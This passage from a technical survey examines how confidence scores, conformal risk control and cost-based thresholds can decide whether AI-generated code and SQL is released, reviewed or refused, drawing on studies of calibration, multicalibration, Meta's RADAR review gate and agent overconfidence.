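The shared mistake also remained after voting when most of the programs in a group had it, although voting removed nearly all the other errors. The results fit a simple calculation in which 18 of the 48 programs have a fault that appears on the same 419 inputs. A random group of three would then include at least two of the faulty programs 31% of the time, and groups would average 131 failures, the same as the measured figure.

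Different models also invent some of the same package names. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of invented names came from only one of their 16 models. In Churilov's study, 104 of the 2,282 names were invented by all five models, and another 128 by four of the five. Checking with a second model would therefore catch many invented names but miss some of the most common ones.

### Confidence and security flaws

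A program can do everything the user asked and still be unsafe. Suppose a function looks up a customer by pasting a typed name into a SQL query. It works for ordinary names, but an attacker can type text that changes the query. If every sample builds the query this way, the samples will agree on ordinary inputs and receive a high score.

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* examined whether models' stated confidence is more accurate about whether code is secure or about whether it works. Three models wrote Python programs for 100 security-sensitive tasks. The researchers asked each model, in separate requests, how likely its program was to work and how likely it was to be secure. They counted a program as secure only if it passed the functional tests and the test attack failed.

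| Model | Programs that work | ECE for function | Secure programs | ECE for security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 0.57 | 14% | 0.41 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 54% | 0.43 | 17% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 14% | 0.77 | 6% | 0.24 |

These figures don't establish the researchers' conclusion that models estimate security more reliably than function. Adding each model's average overconfidence to its success rate gives its average stated confidence, which was above 0.9 for function and between 0.24 and 0.54 for security. Since few programs were secure, lower confidence in all of them would reduce ECE even if the scores didn't distinguish secure programs from vulnerable ones. The study doesn't report AUROC, which would measure how well they did.

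The researchers also asked how secure each program was assuming that it worked, but counted every program that did not work as insecure. When they looked only at working programs, ECE for security fell from 0.46 to 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.25 to 0.15 for Gemini and from 0.41 to 0.29 for Qwen. (The starting values are higher than in the table because the study gives two conflicting sets of results for all programs.) Running functional tests before asking about security therefore removes part of the overconfidence, though in this study it meant discarding 46% to 86% of the programs.

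In both sets of results, high security confidence was a poor reason to trust a program. In the lower set, 17% of all programs by GPT-4o-mini had a security confidence of at least 0.8 but were not secure. Only 14% of its programs were secure, so more than half of its programs with confidence that high must have been insecure or broken. The same calculation gives at least 36% for Gemini and at least 59% for Qwen.

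Confidence was even less reliable when the models had to fix known vulnerabilities in existing projects written in C, Java, PHP and Python. ECE for security rose to about 0.7 for all three models. Part of the increase came from changes that prevented the project from building, but ECE was still about 0.5 for the changes that did build.

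## Acceptance thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

A team can measure what share of the programs scoring above a threshold are wrong, though it can't rule out such mistakes. To do this, it uses a calibration set of programs whose correctness it already knows and counts the wrong ones among those that score above the threshold. With enough programs, the team can use this count to justify a guarantee such as "we are 95% confident that at most 5% of accepted programs are wrong".

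### How many labelled programs it takes

Suppose 20 programs pass the threshold and all are correct. This is weak evidence that the error rate is below 5%, because if 5% of accepted programs were wrong in the long run, 20 in a row would still be correct 36% of the time. For 59 in a row, the chance is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A team that finds no errors among 59 accepted programs can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%.

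A calibration set with a few errors can also be enough if it is larger. If $k$ of $n$ accepted programs are wrong, the team can promise an error rate of at most $r$ when

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}r^j(1-r)^{n-j}\le 0.05.$$

The left side is the chance of finding $k$ or fewer errors if the true rate were $r$. The table gives the number of accepted programs needed for 95% confidence:

| Highest error rate allowed | No errors found | One error | Two errors |
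|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These figures include only accepted programs. If the threshold accepts one program in five, the team has to label about 295 programs to get 59 accepted ones.

Testing on the smallest samples also rejects many good rules. A rule with a true error rate of 3% meets the 5% limit but has only a 17% chance of accepting 59 programs without an error. With 500 accepted programs, the team can allow up to 16 errors, and the same rule passes about two times in three.

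### Why trying many thresholds needs a correction

The calculation assumes that the team chose the threshold before looking at the calibration results. If the team tries many thresholds and keeps one that passes, that one may have passed by chance. If 20 thresholds each have an error rate of 5% and are tested independently, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%. Tests on the same programs aren't independent, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

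The simplest solution is to choose the threshold on one set of programs and test it on another. A team with too few programs for two sets can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed 5% chance of a wrong test result by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, that chance falls to 0.25% per test, and the number of error-free programs needed rises from 59 to 117.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this drawback. The team orders the thresholds in advance, usually from strict to lax, tests each one at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. A bad threshold can pass only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. The sequence should not start with a threshold so strict that it accepts fewer than 59 programs, because that threshold would fail and end the testing.

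### Conformal prediction and risk control

Conformal prediction compares a new case's score with the scores of calibration cases. It assumes the cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, as when all are drawn at random from the same source.

For example, a developer could score 99 programs known to be wrong and accept a new program only if it scores above the tenth-highest of them. If the new program is also wrong, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 10% chance of ranking in the top ten and being accepted.

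This works with any score, although a poor one would also block most of the correct programs. It limits the share of wrong programs that get through, but the share of accepted programs that are wrong (the selective error) still depends on base accuracy. In the earlier example of 1,000 programs, a threshold that let through 10% of the wrong ones gave a selective error of 2% at 90% base accuracy and 15% at 50%.

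Conformal risk control limits the average of a chosen loss. For abstention, the loss is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer, and 0 if it gives a correct answer or none. If a threshold lets through $k$ wrong answers on $n$ calibration tasks, it meets a limit of $\alpha$ when

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The method uses the lowest threshold that meets the error limit. With 254 calibration questions and a 10% limit, that threshold can let through up to 24 wrong answers.

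The limit is on wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the tool declines to answer. If a tool answers 40% of questions and gives a wrong answer to 10% of all questions, a quarter of the answers it shows are wrong. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can produce a rule with a risk above the limit.

### A guarantee for accepted programs

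In *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, Jeong, Kim and Park (2025) bounded selective error itself with 90% confidence. They used fuzzing to collect at least 600 input-output pairs from each task's reference solution. By default, they counted a generated program as correct if it would pass at least 65% of such tests.

The score is the average log-probability of the program's tokens. A binary search looks for the lowest usable threshold, and the method divides the permitted 10% chance of failure among the thresholds it may try. It also adds five percentage points to the estimated error rate to allow for wrong labels. The results for GPT-4o were:

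| Benchmark | Error limit | Error without a filter | Error with the filter | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 30% | 43.1% | 22.4% | 33.7% |
| MBPP | 40% | 29.4% | 30.0% | 99.6% |
| HumanEval | 30% | 20.7% | 4.9% | 16.4% |
| Mercury | 30% | 17.0% | 16.5% | 99.8% |

The filter was necessary only on APPS, because GPT-4o already met the limit on the other three benchmarks. On HumanEval, the filter still rejected most programs, probably because 164 problems are too few to prove that the error rate is below 30%. When Jeong and colleagues left out the five-point allowance, coverage on HumanEval rose to 58%.

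The experiment on APPS also shows that an average error below the limit doesn't guarantee staying below it every time. Accepting the top-scoring half of the programs gave an average error of 29.1%, just under the 30% limit. But the error varied by about 1.4 percentage points between random splits of the data, so it would have exceeded the limit in roughly a quarter of them.

A score that also used test results worked better. With GPT-3.5 on MBPP, the filter cut the error rate from 49% to 15% at 58% coverage. But half of that score came from extra tests based on the reference solution, which a team rarely has for new code.

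### Removing the uncertain parts of a program

A system can remove the low-confidence parts of a program instead of accepting or rejecting the whole program. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, RISCOSET. If a program contains `if gap <= threshold:` and the model's confidence in the comparison sign is low, the method could replace the sign with a blank for a programmer to fill. The resulting partial program represents all the complete programs that could be made by filling in the blank.

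RISCOSET works in five steps:

1. It turns the program into a syntax tree, whose nodes are pieces such as loops, comparisons and variable names. A node's uncertainty, $\pi_v$, is the negative logarithm of its probability given the nodes above it.
2. For an uncertainty budget $\lambda$, it removes as few nodes as possible while keeping the total uncertainty of the remaining nodes within the budget:

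$$\min\sum_v \beta_v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_v \pi_v(1-\beta_v)\le\lambda,$$

   where $\beta_v$ is 1 for a removed node and 0 for a kept one. Removing a node also removes everything below it, and by default the method can cut off only one branch.
3. For each calibration task, it samples 20 more programs and runs tests to find correct ones. It then checks whether the partial program can be completed into any of them.
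4. For each budget, it tests the hypothesis that the share of partial programs with no correct completion is above a chosen limit. It corrects for the number of budgets tested.
5. Of the budgets that pass, it uses the largest, which removes the least code.

The method guarantees, at a confidence level of 90% in the experiments, that the share of new tasks whose partial program has no correct completion stays within the limit. The test is stricter than necessary because it multiplies the usual binomial probability by $e$ (about 2.72), and the study's own proof shows that the test would be valid without this factor. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, the factor raises the number of error-free cases needed from 59 to 78.

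The researchers tested three open models with 32 to 70 billion parameters on HumanEval, MBPP and APPS. At the same level of risk, RISCOSET removed up to 24.5% less code than the best earlier method. The largest reduction was on MBPP with a risk limit of 15%, and the reduction on APPS was 20.3%. The earlier method, from 2023, allowed only one correct program per task and put more restrictions on which parts could be removed.

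The partial programs can still be nearly empty. With a limit of 10% on MBPP, RISCOSET removed 82% of the nodes using fixed-sequence testing and 88% using the Bonferroni correction. Even removing all the code would satisfy the guarantee, because an empty program can always be completed into a correct one.

The gaps also don't always show where the fault is. Under the study's formal definition, a partial program counts as a success if all its nodes and connections appear in a correct program. Adding a line that sorts the list would make the earlier function that compares only neighbours correct, so that function could count as a success with nothing removed and no gap to show that a line is missing.

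### Stopping before the SQL query is written

In *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied conformal prediction to an earlier step, schema linking, in which a model lists the tables and columns a question needs. Their fine-tuned model gave its tokens probabilities close to 1 whether the list was right or wrong, so they trained a probe on each layer's hidden activations to predict the first token at which the list goes wrong, which they call a branching point.

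Conformal prediction turns each probe's output into a set that contains "branching point", "not a branching point" or both. A vote then combines the sets from all layers. If each layer's set has at least a 95% chance of including the right label, the combined set has at least a 90% chance. When the system detects a branching point, it can stop, consult a second model or ask the user which table is relevant. More than 90% of the wrong lists had only one or two branching points, so a user would usually have few questions to answer.

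With human help, the system chose almost all tables and columns correctly on BIRD. But the guarantee doesn't cover the query then written with them. In one of the study's tests, a model that received exactly the right tables and columns still got 28% of BIRD queries wrong, compared with 35% when it received the whole database description. The earlier query that returned $360 instead of $160 also used the right tables and columns.

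The guarantee for schema linking is also weaker than it sounds because it averages over all tokens, and few of them are branching points. If only 1% of tokens were branching points, a probe that always predicted "not a branching point" would be right 99% of the time without finding any errors. The team would need a separate guarantee for branching points, using the method shown above for wrong programs.

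### When new programs differ from the calibration set

All these guarantees assume that new tasks come from the same source as the calibration set. A new model version, project or programming language can break this assumption.

The first is a change in base accuracy, which directly affects selective error. A threshold certified on routine code could fail on harder tasks even if the score ranks programs just as well as before.

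The scores can also shift when the model changes. For example, instruction tuning made OpenCoder more confident in its failing programs. A threshold chosen before the tuning would probably let through many more such programs afterwards, so the team should recalibrate after each change.

Using a filter on new databases does not always push the error rate far above the limit. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) calibrated a text-to-SQL filter on nine databases and tested it on ten others, where the guarantee no longer formally applied. With a limit of 10%, the average share of questions with a wrong answer was between 8.9% and 11.0% for four models. All the databases came from one benchmark, though, so they may differ less from each other than two companies' databases would.

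Differences between users may matter too. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* analysed more than 24 million interactions in code editors. A general Platt-scaling calibrator did not consistently make confidence scores more useful, but a personalised one could help when there was enough data about the user. The study measured whether developers accepted the suggestions, not whether the code was correct.

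### When the labels are wrong

A guarantee limits disagreement with the labels in the calibration set, so it depends on those labels being correct. Liu and colleagues measured this on 508 questions from a harder version of Spider. Each model wrote 50 queries per question. The system grouped the queries by their results, took its answer from the largest group, and used that group's share of the queries as the score. Conformal risk control then set a threshold on the score to limit disagreement with the labels to 10%.

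The usual labels compare results only on the benchmark's own database, which can hide errors such as the orders counted several times. The researchers therefore also compared results on 24 to 59 additional databases for each original one. By this stricter measure, the share of questions with a wrong answer was 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points higher than with the usual labels.

For two models, SQL experts also judged the answers without seeing the reference queries or either set of labels:

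| Questions with a wrong answer, judged by | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original database | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Test suite | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| Experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

According to the experts, a filter with a promised error limit of 10% let through wrong answers to 20.0% and 17.2% of questions. The error rate among the answers it showed was even higher, because these percentages include questions whose answers were withheld and count them as no error.

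The stricter test suite was not a safe substitute for the experts, because it underestimated the risk for one model and overestimated it for the other. The experts agreed that only about 37% of the answers it rejected were wrong, and they found errors in 15% to 18% of those it accepted.

Many of the disagreements come from errors in the benchmark. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the questions have a defective reference query (95% interval 12.2% to 22.8%). One question asks for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searches for the name in lower case, but the database stores it with capital letters, so the query returns nothing. The model found the number, but the benchmark marked its answer wrong.

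The expert figures cover only two related models, with one set of samples each. When the experts found a question unclear, the main calculation used the test suite's label. Under other ways of handling these cases and the experts' disagreements, the original labels still understated the risk by 6 to 12 percentage points.

The source of the labels also affects which score looks best. Agreement-based scores always had a higher AUROC when the labels came from the same databases used to group the queries. With labels from the test suite, grouping queries with the suite's own databases raised AUROC by 0.09 for Kwai-32B and 0.08 for XiYan-32B. With expert labels, the gains were 0.07 for Kwai-32B and 0.015 for XiYan-32B, and the gain for XiYan-32B could be due to chance.

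### One threshold for several languages

A single threshold for several languages can keep the overall error rate within the limit while the rate for one language is far above it. Suppose a threshold accepts 800 Python programs, of which 16 are wrong, and 200 Rust programs, of which 34 are wrong. The overall error rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%, but it is 2% for Python and 17% for Rust.

| Language | Accepted programs | Wrong programs | Selective error |
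|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| Rust | 200 | 34 | 17% |
| Both | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The overall error rate also depends on the mix of languages. If the accepted code shifts to equal amounts of Python and Rust, the error rate rises to 9.5% without any change in the model or the threshold.

Multicalibration addresses this by requiring scores to be calibrated within each group as well as overall. A program can belong to several groups, such as Rust programs and long programs. For a group $g$, the error is the average squared gap between score and accuracy:

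$$\sum_v P(\text{score}=v\mid g)\,\bigl(v-\text{accuracy}_{g,v}\bigr)^2.$$

A common procedure finds the combination of group and score range that contributes most to the error, corrects the scores there, and repeats. If programs in long Rust files score about 0.8 but only 50% are correct, it lowers their scores by 0.3. Unlike Platt scaling, this can change the ranking, because one of these programs may move below a Python program that originally scored lower.

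In Campos and colleagues' 2025 study of multicalibration, the basic version of this procedure overfitted. It makes many corrections based on small numbers of programs, and its skill score for Qwen3-Coder on McEval was −0.12, worse than Platt scaling's. Another version scored 0.32. It uses larger, overlapping score ranges and stops when results on separate data no longer improve. The simpler method of adding a fixed correction for each group scored 0.30, and on MultiPL-E it did better than that version (0.30 versus 0.22).

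The largest improvement was for gpt-oss-20b on LiveCodeBench, where the skill score rose from 0.19 with Platt scaling to 0.76 with multicalibration. This result is harder to interpret because the model failed mostly by not producing any usable code. Grouping by code length may simply have identified missing programs, which a team can detect without a confidence score.

The choice of groups matters because a score can be calibrated in each chosen group and still be miscalibrated in a smaller one. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives an example from computer-security questions. Among answers with a confidence of 70% to 80%, the average confidence was 76% and the accuracy 75%. But accuracy was 50% for answers where the model's written reasoning considered several plausible answers, and 91% for the rest. Adding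 groups based on the reasoning reduced the Brier score by 4.5% to 15% on four question-answering benchmarks, none of which tested code.

Multicalibration improves the scores but doesn't guarantee an error rate for each language. The remaining gap of about 0.19 for Rust on McEval is far too large for a 5% error limit. To show with 95% confidence that Rust meets that limit, a team needs at least 59 accepted Rust programs without an error. To show with the same confidence that ten languages all meet it, the team needs 104 error-free programs per language after a Bonferroni correction.

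### When many programs share the top score

With scores based on agreement, even the strictest threshold can accept too many wrong programs, and more labelled data won't fix this. A program gets the highest possible score when all the samples for its task agree, so many programs may tie at that score. Suppose 400 of 1,000 programs score 1.0 and 32 of those are wrong. The strictest threshold that accepts any programs accepts all 400, with an error rate of 8%. A team that needs 5% can't raise the threshold without rejecting every program, and accepting a random half of the 400 would leave the expected error rate at 8%.

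Liu and colleagues ran into this limit when they grouped queries by their results on the original database and used the test suite's labels. To keep wrong answers to at most 5% of all questions, the system had to withhold every answer for all four models. Grouping the queries by their results on the test suite's databases separated some tied queries, and three of the models could then answer 56% to 63% of the questions. However, the test suite also supplied the labels, so the improvement might be smaller if experts labeled the queries.

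More samples can also break some ties. When the researchers increased the queries per question from 10 to 50, the share of questions with unanimous answers fell by 2 to 14 percentage points. Ties that remain because a model repeats the same mistake need a different signal, such as an answer from a second model.

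## Choosing between release, review and refusal

A team can set a limit on the share of wrong programs, such as 5%, by comparing the expected costs of releasing, reviewing and refusing a program.

### Thresholds from costs

Let $p$ be the probability that a program is wrong. A released error costs $L$, a review costs $R$, and a refusal costs $D$, for instance because an engineer then has to write the code by hand. Reviewers catch a share $c$ of the wrong programs they read and release the rest. The expected costs are

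$$\text{release: } pL, \qquad \text{review: } R + (1-c)\,pL, \qquad \text{refuse: } D.$$

Release is cheaper than review when $pL < R + (1-c)pL$, and refusal is cheaper than review when $D < R + (1-c)pL$. Solving for $p$ gives the two limits:

$$\text{release if } p < \frac{R}{cL}, \qquad \text{refuse if } p > \frac{D-R}{(1-c)L}.$$

Suppose a released error costs 100, a review 4 and a refusal 10, and reviewers catch 80% of errors. The limits are then 4/80, or 5%, and 6/20, or 30%. Three programs show the rule at work:

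| Error probability | Cost of release | Cost of review | Cost of refusal | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 4.4 | 10 | Release |
| 10% | 10 | 6 | 10 | Review |
| 50% | 50 | 14 | 10 | Refusal |

The limits depend heavily on how well people review. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, the limits move to 8% and 12%, so review is the best choice for far fewer programs. If they catch 40%, the limits meet at 10% and review is never worth its cost. Review is worthwhile for some programs only if $R < cD$. Otherwise the team needs a single threshold and should release a program when $p$ is below $D/L$.

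Costs also differ within one project. If the team can undo a faulty change within minutes, $L$ may be 20 instead of 100. Release is then cheapest up to an error probability of 25%, and refusal is never cheapest. For code that moves money, $L$ might be 1,000. Release is then cheapest only up to 0.5%, and refusal is cheapest above 3%.

The formula leaves out the cost of repairing an error that a reviewer finds. If each repair costs another 10, the limits in the example become 5.6% and 21%.

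### Why a good ranking is not enough

The limits are probabilities, so the score must be calibrated, at least near the limits. Suppose a group of programs has a score of 0.96, which implies a 4% error rate, but 12% of them are wrong. The team releases them at an expected cost of 12 each, although reviewing them would cost 6.4. Even a score that ranks programs well can lead to this mistake, because the order alone doesn't show where the 5% limit lies.

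Raw scores can be too inaccurate for this purpose. Bouchard and colleagues measured functional entropy with Gemini-2.5-Pro and found an expected calibration error of 0.15 on Python, 0.21 on Java and 0.11 on SQL. All three exceed the 5% limit, so a team would first have to rescale the scores using its own labelled programs.

A threshold with a guaranteed error rate can still release programs that should be reviewed, because the guarantee limits the average error rate across accepted programs, while the cost rule applies to each program. Suppose a threshold accepts 100 programs, of which 90 have a 3% chance of being wrong and ten have a 23% chance. The average is 5%, which meets a 5% limit. But releasing one of the ten riskier programs costs 23 on average, while reviewing it would cost 8.6.

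### The rule applied to Python, Java and SQL

Changing one input at a time in the earlier calculation for Gemini-2.5-Pro shows whether base accuracy or AUROC matters more. The calculation assumes normal curves and a threshold that lets 10% of wrong programs pass, so its results are only illustrative.

| | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 91% | 53% | 45% |
| AUROC of functional entropy | 0.829 | 0.662 | 0.745 |
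| Correct programs that pass | 52% | 24% | 36% |
| Coverage | 49% | 18% | 22% |
| Selective error | 2% | 27% | 25% |
| Selective error with Python's base accuracy | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| Selective error with Python's AUROC | 2% | 14% | 19% |

The last two rows show that base accuracy accounts for most of the difference. If the model were right as often on Java as on Python, selective error on Java would fall from 27% to 4%. If the score instead ranked Java programs as well as it ranks Python programs, selective error would fall only to 14%.

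The reason is that two factors multiply. If base accuracy is $a$, and a share $t$ of correct programs and a share $f$ of wrong ones pass the threshold, then

$$\frac{\text{wrong programs accepted}}{\text{correct programs accepted}} = \frac{1-a}{a}\times\frac{f}{t}.$$

From Python to Java, the first factor grows about ninefold and the second about twofold. From Python to SQL, the first grows about 12-fold and the second about 1.4-fold.

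If the team has also calibrated the scores, the same curves give the error probability at every score. The example costs, with limits of 5% and 30%, then divide the programs like this:

| | Release | Review | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 54% | 39% | 7% |
| Java | 0% | 12% | 88% |
| SQL | under 1% | 14% | 85% |

On the Python problems, the team can release the programs with the highest confidence scores, about half of the total, and about 2% of those released would be wrong. On the Java and SQL problems, almost no program has an error probability below 5%, so the team shouldn't use the score to release anything.

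Reviewers can still use the score to order their queue. If they have time for 18% of the Java programs and start with the highest scores, 73% of the programs they read will be correct, compared with 53% in random order. For the top 22% of SQL queries, 75% will be correct, compared with 45% in random order. Whether the team refuses the remaining programs depends on the penalty for refusal. If that penalty doubles from 10 to 20, the team should review 99% of the Java programs and 87% of the SQL queries, but the release limit stays the same.

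These conclusions apply to the benchmarks, whose tasks and tests may explain much of the gap between languages. If a model gets 91% of a company's own Java programs right, the company could release about a fifth of them under the same rule, even with an AUROC of 0.662. The Python figures may also be too optimistic, because tied scores and a few errors among the highest-scoring programs could raise the error rate above 2%.

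### What reviewers do with flagged code

A low score helps only if someone has time to read the program properly. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say…* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publisher LeadDev. Of those surveyed, 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. Since adopting AI, 38% said review had become slower and 25% said it had become faster. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits from such answers.

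*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of code changes per developer at the company rose by 51% in a year and that the average change roughly doubled in size. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

When the review queue is full, each extra review delays another, so $R$ should include that delay as well as the engineer's time. Raising $R$ from 4 to 6 in the example moves the limits to 7.5% and 20%. Overload can also lower $c$. In the LeadDev survey, 58% said reviewers understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and 68% said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. A confidence score could help reviewers identify those changes.

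Reviewers may also respond to doubt more strictly when AI wrote the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked reviewers what they would do if they were still uncertain about a change:

| Response | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Block the change until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

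If people behave as they said they would, a low score on an AI-written program may often lead to something close to refusal, even when the team intended a quick check.

A tool can also highlight code that looks doubtful, so that the reviewer doesn't have to search the whole program. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues tested this with 30 programmers in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023). Each programmer corrected three faulty programs from OpenAI's Codex model, one without highlights and two with different kinds of highlights. One kind marked tokens the model had given a low probability, and the other marked tokens that earlier participants had often changed when correcting the same program.

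| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Often-edited tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a ten-minute limit | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
| Usefulness of highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting low-probability tokens did not help programmers. They worked faster and made more targeted edits when often-edited tokens were highlighted instead. The speed gain over having no highlights was only marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

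One program was supposed to convert a number to base 7 but added an extra zero to every result. The highlights based on edits marked only that zero. Those based on probability marked words such as `class`, `if` and `return`, all of which were correct.

The edit-based highlights came from people who had already corrected the same three programs with the help of tests, an advantage no deployed tool would have. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) uses incorrect programs paired with minimal repairs to try to estimate which lines and tokens of new code are likely to need changes. *HiLDe* (2025) keeps highlights based on token probabilities but adds explanations and alternatives. In the earlier function that wrongly used `<=`, such a tool could offer `<`, which the model had given a probability of 0.45.

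A second AI model can do some of the review. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that developers later confirmed. The best AI reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged, and 64.2% of those discovered only afterwards. With the example costs, $c = 0.8$ gives limits of 5% and 30%, while $c = 0.64$ gives about 6% and 17%.

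The reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5% on a company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. Every code change in the benchmark contained a bug, so the results don't show how often the reviewers would object to correct code.

### Sending doubtful code back to the model

A cheaper response to a low score is to have the model try again. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, tested this with three models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. A probe on the model's hidden activations estimated its uncertainty. If the estimate was above a threshold, the model rewrote the program, with at most five attempts, until the estimate fell below it. In a second procedure, the model stopped rewriting only when the program passed the tests. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

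| Model | HumanEval, guided by uncertainty | HumanEval, guided by tests | BigCodeBench, guided by uncertainty | BigCodeBench, guided by tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10 | +6 | −3 | +10 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | −3 | +6 | −4 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | −3 | +26 | +6 | +20 |

Rewriting guided by uncertainty lowered accuracy in five of six cases, and on HumanEval it took more than four times as long as writing one program. However, the researchers used only 31 HumanEval problems, so a three-point drop there amounts to one problem. The results are stronger evidence that such rewriting doesn't reliably help than that it lowers accuracy.

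The gains from tests are probably larger than a team could achieve in practice, because the model could keep trying until it passed the same tests that the benchmark used to measure its final accuracy. A team with such tests would have little need for a confidence score.

Rewriting can lower accuracy because some flagged programs are correct. If the team flags a share $u$ of programs, a share $q_{\text{old}}$ of those are correct and a share $q_{\text{new}}$ of their replacements are correct, accuracy changes by

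$$u\,(q_{\text{new}} - q_{\text{old}}).$$

Suppose the team flags 40% of programs and replaces them. If half of the flagged programs were correct but only 45% of the replacements are, overall accuracy falls by two percentage points. Models also fail some tasks however often they try, as Rathnasuriya and Yang's experiment with 50 attempts showed.

*UA-ChatDev* (2026) reports the opposite result for a system in which several AI agents develop software together. When uncertainty about an intermediate result was high, the system had the agents refine it. According to the paper, this step made the software more reliable but took more time and tokens. Refining a draft is a different task from writing a program from scratch, which may explain part of the disagreement.

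### Risk scores that gate changes at companies

The best-documented gates in industry use a risk score, which estimates how likely a change is to cause an outage. Outage risk differs from functional correctness because an incorrect program may do little damage and a correct one may overload a server.

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes an early system at Meta in which a model trained on past outages ranked code changes by risk. The company held back the riskiest changes for extra review. In busy periods such as Black Friday, it held back half of all changes.

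Meta now also uses the score to decide which changes can skip human review. In the system that Adams and colleagues describe, called RADAR, a change written by an AI tool must pass several checks:

1. The tool that wrote it must have a good record. For tools that follow a preset instruction, this means no outages in the past 60 days and few changes that engineers later undid.
2. The change must be among the safest 20% by risk score, or the safest 50% if the tool is on an approved list.
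3. A language model reads the code, and must find no sign of risk and state a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
4. The change then enters the project after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

Departments can set other limits. The third check relies on verbalised confidence, one of the weakest scores for single programs, but it is only one of several safeguards.

RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed caused outages a fiftieth as often as other changes, and engineers undid them a third as often. But RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe, such as the removal of unused code, so these changes would probably have caused fewer outages with human review too. Meta did not run a random trial among eligible changes, which would have shown the effect of skipping human review.

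The study doesn't settle how strict the threshold should be either. After Meta relaxed one limit from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, RADAR approved 60% of eligible changes, but the researchers don't give the earlier approval rate. They also report that the median time to complete a change fell by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%.

A percentile shows how risky a change is relative to other changes, not how likely it is to fail. "The safest 50%" always includes half of the changes, whether one in a thousand changes causes an outage or one in ten.

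Other companies use or are considering similar methods:

- Amazon's Prime Video relies on deployment freezes, which block safe and risky changes alike. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) proposes a risk model instead, which caught 83% of risky changes in tests. The complexity of the code was a better predictor than the number of changed lines.
- *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company, which it does not name, that has moved from seasonal freezes to risk scores.
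- CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes go out without human review. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review lose this freedom until their record improves.

Smaller teams can try the approach with *DRS-OSS* (2025), an open-source tool that scores the risk of each change and can help route reviews or choose which tests to run.

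For AI-generated code, a team could use both kinds of score. The confidence score estimates $p$, and the risk score helps to estimate $L$.

### Agents that edit whole repositories

Most confidence scores in the studies above apply to a single function or query, but coding agents produce patches, which are sets of changes to several files in a repository. Suppose a patch changes four functions, each with a 95% chance of being correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four are correct is 81%, and even then the functions may fail to work together.

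Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes 107 lines in four files on average. A second agent, based on the same model, estimated the chance of success:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after seeing the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
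| AUROC before the work began | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after seeing the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC when told to look for bugs first | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Seeing the finished patch did not help the agents predict success and may even have misled them. But with only 100 tasks, each AUROC has a margin of error of about ±0.12 or more, so the differences between the last three rows could be due to chance.

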